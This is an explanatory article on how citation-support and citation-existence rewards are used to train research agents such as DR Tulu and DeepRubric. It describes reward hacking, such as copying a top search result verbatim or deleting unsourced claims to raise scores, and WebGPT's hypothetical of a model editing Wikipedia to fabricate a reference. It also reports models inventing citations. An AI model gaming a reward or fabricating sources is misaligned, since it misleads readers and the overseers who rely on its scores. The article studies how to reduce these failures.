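# Rewarding citation accuracy and source attribution in research agents

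## How a research agent cites and how its citations are scored

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching, reading sources over several steps and writing an answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one under the name "deep research". The citations let a reader check the answer, but a link can be dead, and the cited page can be unrelated to the sentence that cites it or can cover the right subject but contradict the sentence. Some developers try to remove these faults with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers disagree about what the reward should measure in a citation, and some doubt that citations should have a separate reward.

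### From question to cited report

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research agent with public code and training data. At each step, the model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, writes the answer, or marks a citation inside the answer. When it calls a tool, it stops writing while software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model works from. The agent has a web search that returns short extracts from the top results, a browser that returns the text of a page, and a search over scientific papers that returns paragraphs. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. Before reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues gave the model sample runs to imitate, in which questions that needed long answers averaged roughly three to five tool calls.

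Each extract has an identifier. To cite an extract, the model puts a pair of tags around a claim and writes the identifier in the opening tag. A claim here is the unit of text whose citation is checked, usually a sentence or a single statement from one. This mechanism doesn't ensure that the claim agrees with the extract. The model generates the identifier like any other text, so it can write the wrong one, or one that no tool returned.

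Agents differ in what a citation points to. Shao and colleagues observe that commercial systems typically link to a whole web page. A citation to a document, such as a journal article with its registered identifier, is more stable but still leaves the reader to find the right passage. DR Tulu cites a snippet, the few sentences that the tool returned, stored unchanged. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, cut their sources into 100-word passages, partly because people verify a passage more easily than a page and partly because more passages then fit into what a model can read at once. But short passages can lose context, so a sentence that the page goes on to qualify or reject may look like firm evidence.

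### What a reward can test

A reward can depend on whether the cited source exists, is relevant to the claim, and supports it. A program can easily test whether the source exists by requesting its address and checking that the server returns a page, or by looking up its identifier in the store of snippets. A citation that passes this test is called resolvable. To test relevance and support, a person or a language model has to read the source.

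*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a source that is relevant but does not support the claim. A report claims that the Taylor series is a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The book covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. Leung and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, deliberately included many such mismatches in a test set of 624 claim-citation pairs. By their labels, 98.4% of the links worked, 79.3% of the sources were relevant and only 18.4% supported the claim. The last figure is low by design, so it does not estimate how often working agents err. A reward for live links alone would still have passed nearly everything in the set.

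### What counts as support

A source supports a claim when a reader given only that source would accept the claim as stated there. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) defines this standard more formally as "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s*, made at time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

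Under this definition, the statement has to make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" fails because nobody can tell who he is or when this was, so Rashkin and colleagues first replace it with its meaning in context, that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The time of the statement also matters, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was once false and later became true. The source doesn't have to state the claim explicitly. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 is enough, although the hearer has to subtract to get his age.

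It is less clear how much background knowledge the hearer may add. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues list this among the cases that are hard to judge, because background knowledge varies from person to person. The standard is therefore ambiguous in some cases even for careful human readers, and an automatic check built on it will be too.

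Support is also different from truth, because a claim can follow perfectly from its source and still be false if the source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes an OpenAI model that browsed the web, gives an example of the model quoting from unreliable sources. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, the model answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. A reward that measures only support gives the same score to a faithful account of a bad page as to a faithful account of a good one. It also gives no credit for a true claim if the agent cites the wrong page for it.

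### Checkers

Training requires scoring many thousands of answers, far more than people can read, so developers use a checker, an automatic system that decides whether a source supports a claim.

One type is the entailment classifier, a model trained only to judge whether one text follows from another, using labelled pairs. It takes the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, then outputs a probability that the claim follows, which a cut-off turns into yes or no. Gao and colleagues used a classifier called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. TRUE has no verdict for partial support, and Gao and colleagues report that this makes their precision scores lower than human ones.

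The other type is the judge model, a general language model that receives the claim, the source and written grading instructions. Shao and colleagues had their judge rate support as full, partial or absent, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. When a claim had no citation, the judge had to decide whether it needed one, which an entailment classifier cannot be asked to do. A judge model can also grade an answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria that together determine the reward. The instructions make a judge model flexible, but they also make its verdicts depend on their wording and on the model used. How well either type of checker agrees with human readers has to be measured, and it varies with the kind of claim.

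### Citation recall and citation precision

A checker's verdicts on single claims must be combined into a score for the whole answer. The usual method comes from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts nine studies that reused it.

Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support. A classifier's output φ(*premise*, *claim*) is 1 if the claim follows from the premise and 0 if not. For a claim *s* with cited passages *C*, recall is 1 if the agent cited at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The passages in *C* are joined together to form the premise. The answer's score is the average over its claims. Gao and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim, so a single unsupported clause gives the whole sentence a recall of 0.

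Recall alone would leave citation padding free of charge. An agent could attach extra passages that contribute nothing, and the joined text would in most cases go on supporting the claim. Citation precision, the share of citations that contribute to supporting their claim, puts a price on that. ALCE counts a passage *c* as irrelevant when both of these hold:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

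A citation is irrelevant if its passage cannot support the claim alone and the other passages cited for the claim still support it. A citation scores 1 if its claim has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the average of these scores over all the citations in the answer.

Take the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and suppose an agent cites two passages. One gives his birth date and the release date, and the other describes a Beatles tour. Together the passages support the claim, so recall is 1. The passage with the dates supports the claim alone and scores 1. The tour passage does not support the claim, and without it the claim still stands, so it is irrelevant and scores 0. Precision is 1/2. Applying the same rule to other sets of passages for the same claim gives these scores:

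| Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date in one passage, release date in another | 1 | 1 |
| Two passages that each give both dates | 1 | 1 |
| One passage with both dates, one with only the birth date | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two passages with only the birth date, one with only the release date | 1 | 1/3 |
| One passage with only the birth date | 0 | 0 |

ALCE does not require the smallest possible set of sources, so two complete passages both count. Gao and colleagues allow redundant sources because human writers cite them to add credibility, and readers may welcome several on a matter such as medical advice. The rule works less well in the third and fourth rows. A passage with the birth date is of some use to a reader, but it scores 0 if another passage makes it unnecessary. In the fourth row, both birth-date passages score 0, although the claim would be unsupported without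 at least one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support. Later work also uses "recall" and "precision" for somewhat different quantities. For instance, precision in DR Tulu's reward measures only whether the cited text is relevant to the claim.

Gao and colleagues gave the early 2023 version of ChatGPT five retrieved passages per question. On ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia as the source, it reached a citation recall of 73.6 and a citation precision of 72.5, out of 100. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the figures were 51.1 and 50.0. They also had the model answer from memory, then used software to attach the closest passage to each sentence. On ELI5, the answers from memory covered more of the expected content than the answers written from passages (18.6 against 12.0), but their citation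 recall was only 15.5. A reward based only on citations would therefore have ranked the less informative answers higher.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning the model under training is called the policy. Many recent projects, DR Tulu among them, train the policy with some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

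$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the changes small, a cap limits how much the policy can gain by shifting a token's probability in one update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

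Suppose four answers receive support rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, where the reward rises with the share of claims that a checker finds supported. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce the best-cited answer and less likely to produce the worst, while the two in the middle have no effect.

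In the basic version of GRPO, all tokens in an answer share one advantage, so if an answer has nine well-supported sentences and one invented source, training can reinforce all ten. If all the answers in a group are equally badly cited, the policy learns nothing from them, because only differences within the group count. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. With two answers in a group, rewards of 0.60 and 0.61 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2 and 0.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little. It adds that dropping the division removes the bias but gives less weight to questions that the policy rarely gets right. For a support reward, the bias means that if the checker scores some phrasing slightly higher, that can cause a full-sized update when the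 answers are otherwise level.

That can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy scores higher in a way its designers did not intend, without giving better answers. This does not require any intent by the model. If one answer in a group exploits a gap in the scoring, it earns a positive advantage, and answers like it become more common in the next round. Gao and colleagues point out such a gap in their own ALCE citation measures. An answer that copies out the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores. They measure fluency and correctness separately, partly to catch such answers. Shao and colleagues also mention that verbatim copying can raise citation precision. To counter this, they have a language model compare the sampled answers during training and write new criteria that penalise whatever tricks have appeared.

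### How citing became a training target

The first systems to train a model on its citations relied on human judgement. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. When the model quoted a passage, the browser saved it with the page title and domain as a reference for the final answer. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of browser use, then about 21,500 comparisons in which they chose the better of two answers, each shown with its references. A reward model learned from those choices to predict which answer people would prefer, and its score became the reward.

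Nakano and colleagues wanted references mainly to help the people comparing answers. People can judge how well a set of sources supports a claim more easily, and with more agreement, than they can judge whether the claim is true, which takes research and often expertise. Nakano and colleagues also recognized that this procedure gave the model an incentive to pick references that the judges would find convincing, even where those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They added that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. WebGPT had no direct way to do this because it could only search and follow existing links.

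DeepMind's GopherCite followed a few months later. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had a 280-billion-parameter model attach a quotation to each answer, and restricted its output so that the quotation had to match the retrieved document exactly. Raters marked whether an answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict the preference and, as a side task, whether an answer was both plausible and supported. It received only the quotation, not the surrounding document, so it could not detect a quotation taken out of context.

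Raters found GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on 115 short factual questions and 67% of the time on 121 questions from ELI5, with margins of six or seven points either way. In both GopherCite and WebGPT, the reward model helped more when used to choose among finished answers than when used for training. On the factual questions, reinforcement learning raised the score of GopherCite's first answer from 50% to 61%, while using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, without reinforcement learning, gave the 80%. For WebGPT, people preferred the version with reinforcement learning to the purely imitative one 58% of the time, and preferred the best of 64 imitative answers 68% of the time.

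Menick and colleagues had also told their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, a stricter standard than that of Rashkin and colleagues. Even so, GopherCite was no more truthful than before on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

Both systems needed tens of thousands of human comparisons, but ALCE's measures need none once the classifier exists. Gao and colleagues built these measures to evaluate models. Huang, Hu and colleagues soon used recall and precision as rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024).

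## The case for rewarding each supported claim

A research agent's report may contain thirty or forty claims, some with good sources and some without. If a grader gives the whole report one mark, a low mark doesn't show which sentences were at fault. Support is easier to judge claim by claim than most qualities of a report. A checker needs only the claim and the few sentences cited for it, not a model answer, which nobody has for most open research questions. The case for a per-claim reward is that these judgments are available anyway, so training should use them.

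Scoring each claim separately also reduces the effect of random checking errors. If a checker errs at random on one claim in ten, its errors add up to roughly the same amount in every long answer, so they barely affect the ranking of the answers. With a single overall mark, there are no other marks to offset an error. But if the checker favours a certain style of writing, the same error recurs in claim after claim and doesn't average out.

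### Putting the reward where the citation is

Huang and colleagues tested the argument directly in 2024. Software retrieved five passages for each question, and the model, which was not an agent, wrote an answer with the passage numbers in brackets. They started from LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on ChatGPT answers that included citations. Then they trained it further on about 3,000 questions drawn equally from ASQA (the ambiguous factual questions in Gao and colleagues' benchmark), ELI5, and QAMPARI (questions whose answers are lists).

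The training used three rewards. For correctness, each question came with a list of key facts, and the model gained 0.2 for each fact in its answer and lost 0.2 for each one missing. For citation recall, it gained 0.2 for each sentence that the cited passages supported and lost 0.2 for each sentence they didn't support. For citation precision, it gained 0.2 for each citation that passed ALCE's test of relevance and lost 0.2 for each one that failed.

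Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning and attached each reward to the part of the text it scored. They put a sentence's recall score on its last token, a citation's precision score on its closing bracket, and the correctness score on the answer's last token. With PPO as the training method, the low score for a bad citation in the second sentence therefore mainly affects the words just before it and doesn't affect later sentences.

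For comparison, they added the same three rewards together and assigned the sum, which they call a holistic reward, to the last token of the answer. The comparison is fair because both versions use the same verdicts from the same classifier and differ only in whether the model receives them separately or as a total.

Huang and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and is then trained to imitate the one that scores highest. The holistic version picked the best of 16 complete answers. The fine-grained version kept eight partial answers, sampled two next sentences for each, and kept the best eight of those 16, repeating this until the answers were complete. This search can combine a good first sentence with a good second one even if no complete sample contained both.

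The table gives the citation scores, out of 100, on two of the three datasets.

| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 14.1 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| Imitation of ChatGPT | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning, holistic | 75.8 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning, fine-grained | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
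| Then rejection sampling, holistic | 74.9 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
| Then rejection sampling, fine-grained | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Then both, holistic | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Then both, fine-grained | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

With both methods combined, the fine-grained rewards beat the holistic one by 3 points of citation recall and 7 of citation precision on ASQA, and by about 5 and 10 points on ELI5. The final model also cited better than ChatGPT, the model it had first imitated, which scored 74.7 and 71.0 on ASQA and 50.9 and 47.6 on ELI5. Scores on QAMPARI hardly changed, with citation recall rising from 18.7 after imitation to 19.5 at the end.

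These results are good evidence for fine-grained scoring but weaker evidence for fine-grained reinforcement learning. When Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, making the rewards fine-grained added about two points of precision, half a point of recall on ASQA, and nothing to recall on ELI5. Most of the advantage came from rejection sampling, where the sentence-by-sentence search found better examples to imitate. The untrained model cited very few of its sentences. Training it on a few thousand examples of cited answers raised its recall on ASQA from 14 to 75, the largest gain in the table, before any rewards were used. The same classifier gave the rewards and the final scores, so some of the later gain may be specific to that classifier.

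### What a correctness reward leaves out

Rewarding good answers may not be enough to produce good citations, even if a model has to use its sources to get the facts right. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing rewards, using rejection sampling on each dataset separately. On ASQA, citation recall was 77.7 with all three rewards and 49.5 without the two citation rewards. Without those two, the answers were slightly longer and contained slightly more of the key facts (41.3% against 40.2%), but only about half of the sentences had citations that supported them. On ELI5, citation recall was 61.3 with the citation rewards and 41.1 without them.

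This is the clearest result in favour of rewarding citations in their own right, though on ELI5 the model with all three rewards covered less of the expected content (11.9%) than the model trained on correctness alone (13.6%). Removing the correctness reward instead raised citation recall by less than two points on ASQA and ELI5, and slightly lowered correctness. On QAMPARI correctness fell much more, with recall of the correct list items dropping from 17.5 to 12.6. A citation reward therefore seems to need to be combined with a reward for content.

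Huang and colleagues then tested their jointly trained models on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions kept out of training. After imitation alone, an automatic checker judged that citations supported 51.3% of the sentences. The holistic reward raised this to 59.4% and the fine-grained rewards to 66.1%. The share of claims rated factually correct barely changed, from 83.5% after imitation to 83.8% at the end of training, so the training made the answers easier to check but not noticeably more accurate. The final model also wrote about 14% fewer sentences than the model after imitation, which probably accounts for part of the gain in citation support.

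They also read 30 answers by the final model and sorted the citation errors by type. The percentages they report fit a total of 19 errors. In twelve, the model misread what it cited, usually by distorting a fact in a single passage. In six, it cited a passage irrelevant to the answer, and in one, it confused two passage numbers. These citations all pointed to real passages, so a reward based only on whether the source exists would have missed all 19 errors.

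### A support reward for open questions

Huang and colleagues' correctness reward depended on lists of key facts, which somebody had to compile for each question. No such list exists for the questions people ask a research agent. When Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, they used rubrics instead and added a citation reward that needs no reference answer.

The calculation starts by splitting the finished answer into claims and recording which snippet identifiers each claim cites. Software looks up those identifiers in a store of every snippet the agent's tools returned, then joins the snippets cited for each claim into one text. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates how well that text supports the claim. Full support gives a recall *r* of 1, partial support gives 0.5, and no support gives 0.

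If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. The claim gets a recall of 0 if it does, as a factual statement would, and 1 if it doesn't, which is usually the case for a transition or a summary of earlier text. Without this test, an agent could keep its score high by citing only its safest claims. The judge then decides whether the joined text is relevant to the claim, and sets the precision *p* to 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Claims without citations get a precision of 1 by default.

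For each claim, the reward combines recall and precision into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

The score is 0 if *r* and *p* are both 0. The harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low, so a claim cannot make up for an unsupportive source with a relevant one. The citation reward for the whole answer is then

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

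where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average over all claims and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of distinct cited identifiers that the store contains. An answer without any citations has an $R_{\text{fmt}}$ of 0, so it can never score above 0.6, even if none of its claims needs a source.

Suppose an agent writes three claims about a bridge. First, it says the bridge opened in 1954, and cites a snippet that gives this date. Second, it says construction took eight years and cost four million pounds, and cites two identifiers. One identifier leads to a snippet that confirms the eight years but doesn't mention the cost, and the agent made up the other identifier. Third, it gives the number of cars that cross each day, with no citation.

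The first claim has full support, so *r* and *p* are both 1 and F1 is 1. The second has partial support from a relevant text, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. The third needed a citation and scores 0. The average is 0.556. Two of the three identifiers exist, so $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 0.667, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.60.

The next table shows what the agent would gain from changing one thing in this answer.

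| Change | Mean F1 | Share of identifiers that resolve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| Drop the cost from the second claim | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| Remove the invented identifier | 0.556 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Delete the third claim | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.77 |
| Cite a new snippet that supports the third claim | 0.889 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

All four changes raise the reward. Finding a source for the traffic figure is the most useful change for a reader and raises the reward most, but deleting the figure raises it nearly as much and takes no searching. The citation reward can't account for whether a reader wanted the figure. DR Tulu uses its rubric for that, which can include a criterion that the answer covers the point.

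The precision term can change the score only when the judge's relevance and support ratings contradict each other. If the judge finds no support, F1 is 0 whatever the precision. If it finds full or partial support, the text must have been relevant, so precision is 1. In practice, a cited claim scores 1, 0.667 or 0 depending on support alone. Because the judge reads the snippets for a claim together, an extra one that adds nothing usually doesn't lower the score.

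This formula also departs from the argument for dense rewards in a more serious way. DR Tulu checks each claim separately, but the 0.60 in the example enters GRPO as part of a single score for the whole answer, so the sentence with the good date and the sentence with the invented identifier get the same training signal. By Huang and colleagues' definition, this is a holistic reward, even though it is calculated in a fine-grained way. It can still work, because answers with more supported claims tend to rank higher in their group, and over thousands of groups training should favor the habits that lead to support, but it takes more answers to learn which sentence was at fault.

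Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reused this reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* to train another agent of the same size. They kept the F1 score for each claim and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but made the second part of the formula stricter. That part now multiplies the share of identifiers that resolve by the share of cited claims that are long enough to mean something (at least 18 characters and four words or similar units). It also depends, to a smaller extent, on how evenly the citations are spread through the answer and on whether there are at least six different ones. The three claims about the bridge would score between 0.54 and 0.56 under these rules, mainly because they have only two valid sources rather than six.

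### Citation scores before and after training

Both teams started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate sample runs by a stronger model. Shao and colleagues used about 16,000 of these runs, and Zhu and colleagues used 200. Both teams measured citation precision and recall on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 100 questions that require synthesizing scientific papers. Precision measures whether cited sources support the statements that cite them, and recall measures whether statements that need a citation have a valid one.

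| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to search and cite | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DR Tulu after 4,000 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric after imitation | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric after 75 steps | 89.3 | 72.1 |
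| DeepRubric after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

DR Tulu gained 25 points of precision and 20 of recall between imitation training and its final version. Both gains are much larger than those Huang and colleagues got from reinforcement learning. DR Tulu's gains also don't depend on a shared checker, because the judge in training was GPT-4.1-mini and the benchmark uses Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The final scores compare well with those of commercial systems from 2025. OpenAI's Deep Research had a precision of 77.4 and a recall of 43.1, and Perplexity's had 47.3 and 37.6. The comparison is not quite even, because those systems link to whole pages, which Shao and colleagues had to download to check, and a failed download could count against the system. They also report that Ai2 ScholarQA, a hand-built pipeline around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, reached 92.4 and 81.2. So a developer who controls each step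 of the writing can get better citations than DR Tulu's without training a model on a citation reward, though at several hundred times the cost per question.

It is hard to tell how much of DR Tulu's gain is due to the citation reward, because the reward was active for only about a third of the training. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650, when it had levelled off and was slowing training badly. Each step involved 256 answers. If each answer has 36 cited claims, about as many as the trained model writes on this benchmark, and the judge rates support and relevance separately, each step requires about 18,000 requests to the judge. They switched the reward on again from step 3,350 to the end because, in their words, citation performance was dropping.

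The scores in the table are partly consistent with that account. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, with the reward off, precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4. At step 4,000, after 650 more steps with the reward on, precision had recovered, but recall had fallen further. Over the same period, the benchmark's content score rose from 84.8 to 92.4, so the later model may have made more claims than it could find sources for.

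This suggests that citing decays when nothing rewards it, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment. But DR Tulu was trained in one long run, and the rubrics changed throughout. Some of the rubrics also concerned citations, and a separate format reward gave credit for including at least one citation. When Shao and colleagues compared two shorter runs from step 650 onwards, overall benchmark scores were about the same with and without the citation reward. The rise from 65.3 to 90.5 therefore reflects the whole training procedure, not the support reward alone.

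DeepRubric's gains after imitation were smaller, 7.6 points of precision and 10.8 of recall, because it started much higher. Its 200 sample runs came from GPT-5.1, and the model cited better after imitating them than DR Tulu did after imitating 16,000. The quality of the examples apparently matters more here than their number. As with LLaMA-2, a good part of the skill came from imitation. Recall stopped improving halfway through reinforcement learning, reaching 72.1 after 75 steps and 72.2 after 140. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of building the rubrics but kept the reward's components fixed in those tests, so they didn't isolate the effect of the citation reward either.

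Zhu and colleagues' main finding is that DeepRubric matched DR Tulu's average over three benchmarks (68.3 against 68.2) with 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning instead of 9,700. That comparison uses DR Tulu at step 1,900. The final DR Tulu, after 27,000 GPU-hours, averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks, and a DeepRubric model with twice as many training questions reached 69.4. Zhu and colleagues attribute this efficiency to better rubrics. They split a topic into narrower and narrower questions, find documents for each, and only then write the research question and its criteria, so known evidence supports each factual criterion.

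Few other agents provide evidence on this point. Shao and colleagues list six other open agents with trained models, including Search-R1, WebThinker and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, and mark all six as giving no citations. Most of these are trained mainly on short questions with one correct answer, which a program can check against an answer key. Training an agent to output only a name or a date doesn't reward it for citing sources, and its output contains nothing a support reward could score.

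### How much one claim counts

Even a good rubric may not be enough to handle citations on its own, as a test by Zhu and colleagues suggests. They took 750 reports by their agent and made a copy of each with three to five facts replaced by plausible errors, such as a wrong name or year. Then they checked whether a rubric would score the original above the copy. Rubrics written from the question, with the help of a search, did so for 86.8% of the pairs. Their own evidence-based rubrics did so for 93.9%, but 46 of the altered copies still scored as well as the original or better.

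Rubric scoring can be expected to miss some errors, because DeepRubric's rubrics average seven criteria, about four of them factual, while a report contains dozens of claims. A wrong year in a sentence that no criterion covers doesn't change the score. A per-claim check covers every claim in the report, including those nobody thought of when writing the rubric. If the year is 1954 in the snippet and 1945 in the report, the judge is shown both. This coverage is probably the best reason to use a support reward alongside a rubric, though Zhu and colleagues didn't run the same test on their citation reward.

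Finding an error helps only if the verdict makes a difference to the training. DeepRubric's total reward weights the rubric at 0.5, overall format at 0.2, citations at 0.2 and the number of searches at 0.1. Mean F1 makes up 0.6 of the citation part, so support accounts for 0.12 of the total. In an answer with 36 claims, turning one unsupported claim into a fully supported one adds about 0.003. Moving up one grade on one of seven equally weighted rubric criteria adds about 0.018, more than five times as much, so an agent that has to choose between the two gets more reward from improving its rubric grade.

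By contrast, an agent that leaves half of its claims unsourced throughout an answer loses 0.06, as much as three or four grades on the rubric. With these weights, the reward can teach a model to cite and to choose snippets that fit, but it does little to discourage the occasional sentence that goes beyond its source. This may explain why both agents' scores rose quickly and then stalled while more than a quarter of the statements that needed a valid citation still lacked one, though other explanations are possible. A developer could raise the weight of the citation reward, but this might make the content worse if Huang and colleagues' results carry over. Alternatively, the developer could follow Huang and colleagues and attach each verdict to its own sentence, so that one bad claim in 36 gets its own penalty.

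## The case for rewarding only citations that can be looked up

Whether a source supports a claim is partly a matter of judgment, so a support reward depends on a judge model, which DR Tulu's training had to call thousands of times per step. Checking whether the source exists is simpler, because a program can look it up and usually get the same yes-or-no answer each time. The case for an existence reward is that lookups cost less than a judge model and are harder to game.

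Goyal argues for rewarding only citations that can be looked up in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford. An invented reference has a plausible title and authors and a well-formed DOI (the registered code that identifies a journal article). People who rate answers often miss it, and a reward model trained on their ratings can learn the same mistake. A lookup rejects any reference that no index lists, however convincing it looks. Language models are also poor at judging whether citations are valid. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that models asked to do this were right 38% of the time on average, and that most did worse than guessing.

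### How often models invent references

All 13 models tested in *GhostCite* invented citations, at rates from 14% to 95%. The rate was 28% for publications from 2000 and 99% for publications from 2025, presumably because the models' training data included little or none of the newest work.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, quote an earlier estimate of 11% to 57% for commercially deployed models. Their own tests suggest the problem is much smaller for agents that search. They ran 14 models as research agents with web access, and 94% to 100% of the links worked for the 11 commercial models. Some of the failures were probably real pages that block automated requests. But search doesn't eliminate hallucinations. Commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they query a case-law database before answering, according to work by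 Magesh and colleagues (2025) that Naboulsi (2026) cites in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* That figure covers all hallucinations, not only invented cases.

Invented references have also reached published papers, at a far lower rate. *GhostCite* covers 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. A matching program flagged 2,530 citations, about one in 870, because no indexed title was close enough. A flag doesn't prove that a reference is fake, since people mistyped references long before language models and no index is complete. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of four large collections, therefore uses the share of unmatched citations before language models as a baseline and attributes only the later excess to the models. This can estimate how common invented references are, but it can't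 identify which ones are invented, and a training reward has to decide about each citation.

### What a lookup can get wrong

The check that uses the fewest resources is to look for each cited identifier in the agent's retrieval log, the record of what its tools returned. This needs no outside service and takes almost no time. DR Tulu's reward includes this check.

A program can look up references written out in full in scholarly indexes. If a reference has a DOI, Goyal's program first looks that up and compares the title it finds with the title in the reference. Otherwise it searches Crossref and OpenAlex, two large indexes, and scores the closest match, mostly on the title but also on the authors, year and journal. The reference passes with a score of at least 70.

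For web pages, a program reads the server's status code, which is 200 for success, 404 for a missing page and 403 if the server refuses access.

Each check makes characteristic mistakes in both directions:

| Check | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier in the retrieval log | The wrong snippet, if the agent retrieved it at some point | A real work that the agent recalled without retrieving it |
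| DOI or title lookup | A real title with the wrong authors | Works missing from the index, such as court decisions, web pages and some preprints |
| Server status | Any live page, including a site's front page | Pages behind a paywall, slow pages, and pages that block programs |

Goyal's program accepts a reference with an exact title and year even if every author is wrong, because the title contributes about 67 points and the year another 40, which is enough to clear the threshold.

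Goyal tested the program on 47 references whose status was known. It passed no invented references and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. But it rejected only 12 of the 47, so at most 12 were invented, which is too few to show that false passes are rare.

Naboulsi got much worse results from a lookup in several databases, including one for US court decisions. The lookup agreed with hand-made labels on only 46% of 50 sampled citations. Since 44 of the 50 were real, most of the errors must have been failures to confirm real works. In a later sample, only 12 of the 20 citations that the lookup had passed were correct. Naboulsi then added a language model with web search to review the citations that the databases had not confirmed. Agreement on the first sample rose to 96%, compared with the 88% that marking every citation as real would have scored. So deciding whether a reference exists can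 also require a judge model, at least when the references include court cases and obscure papers.

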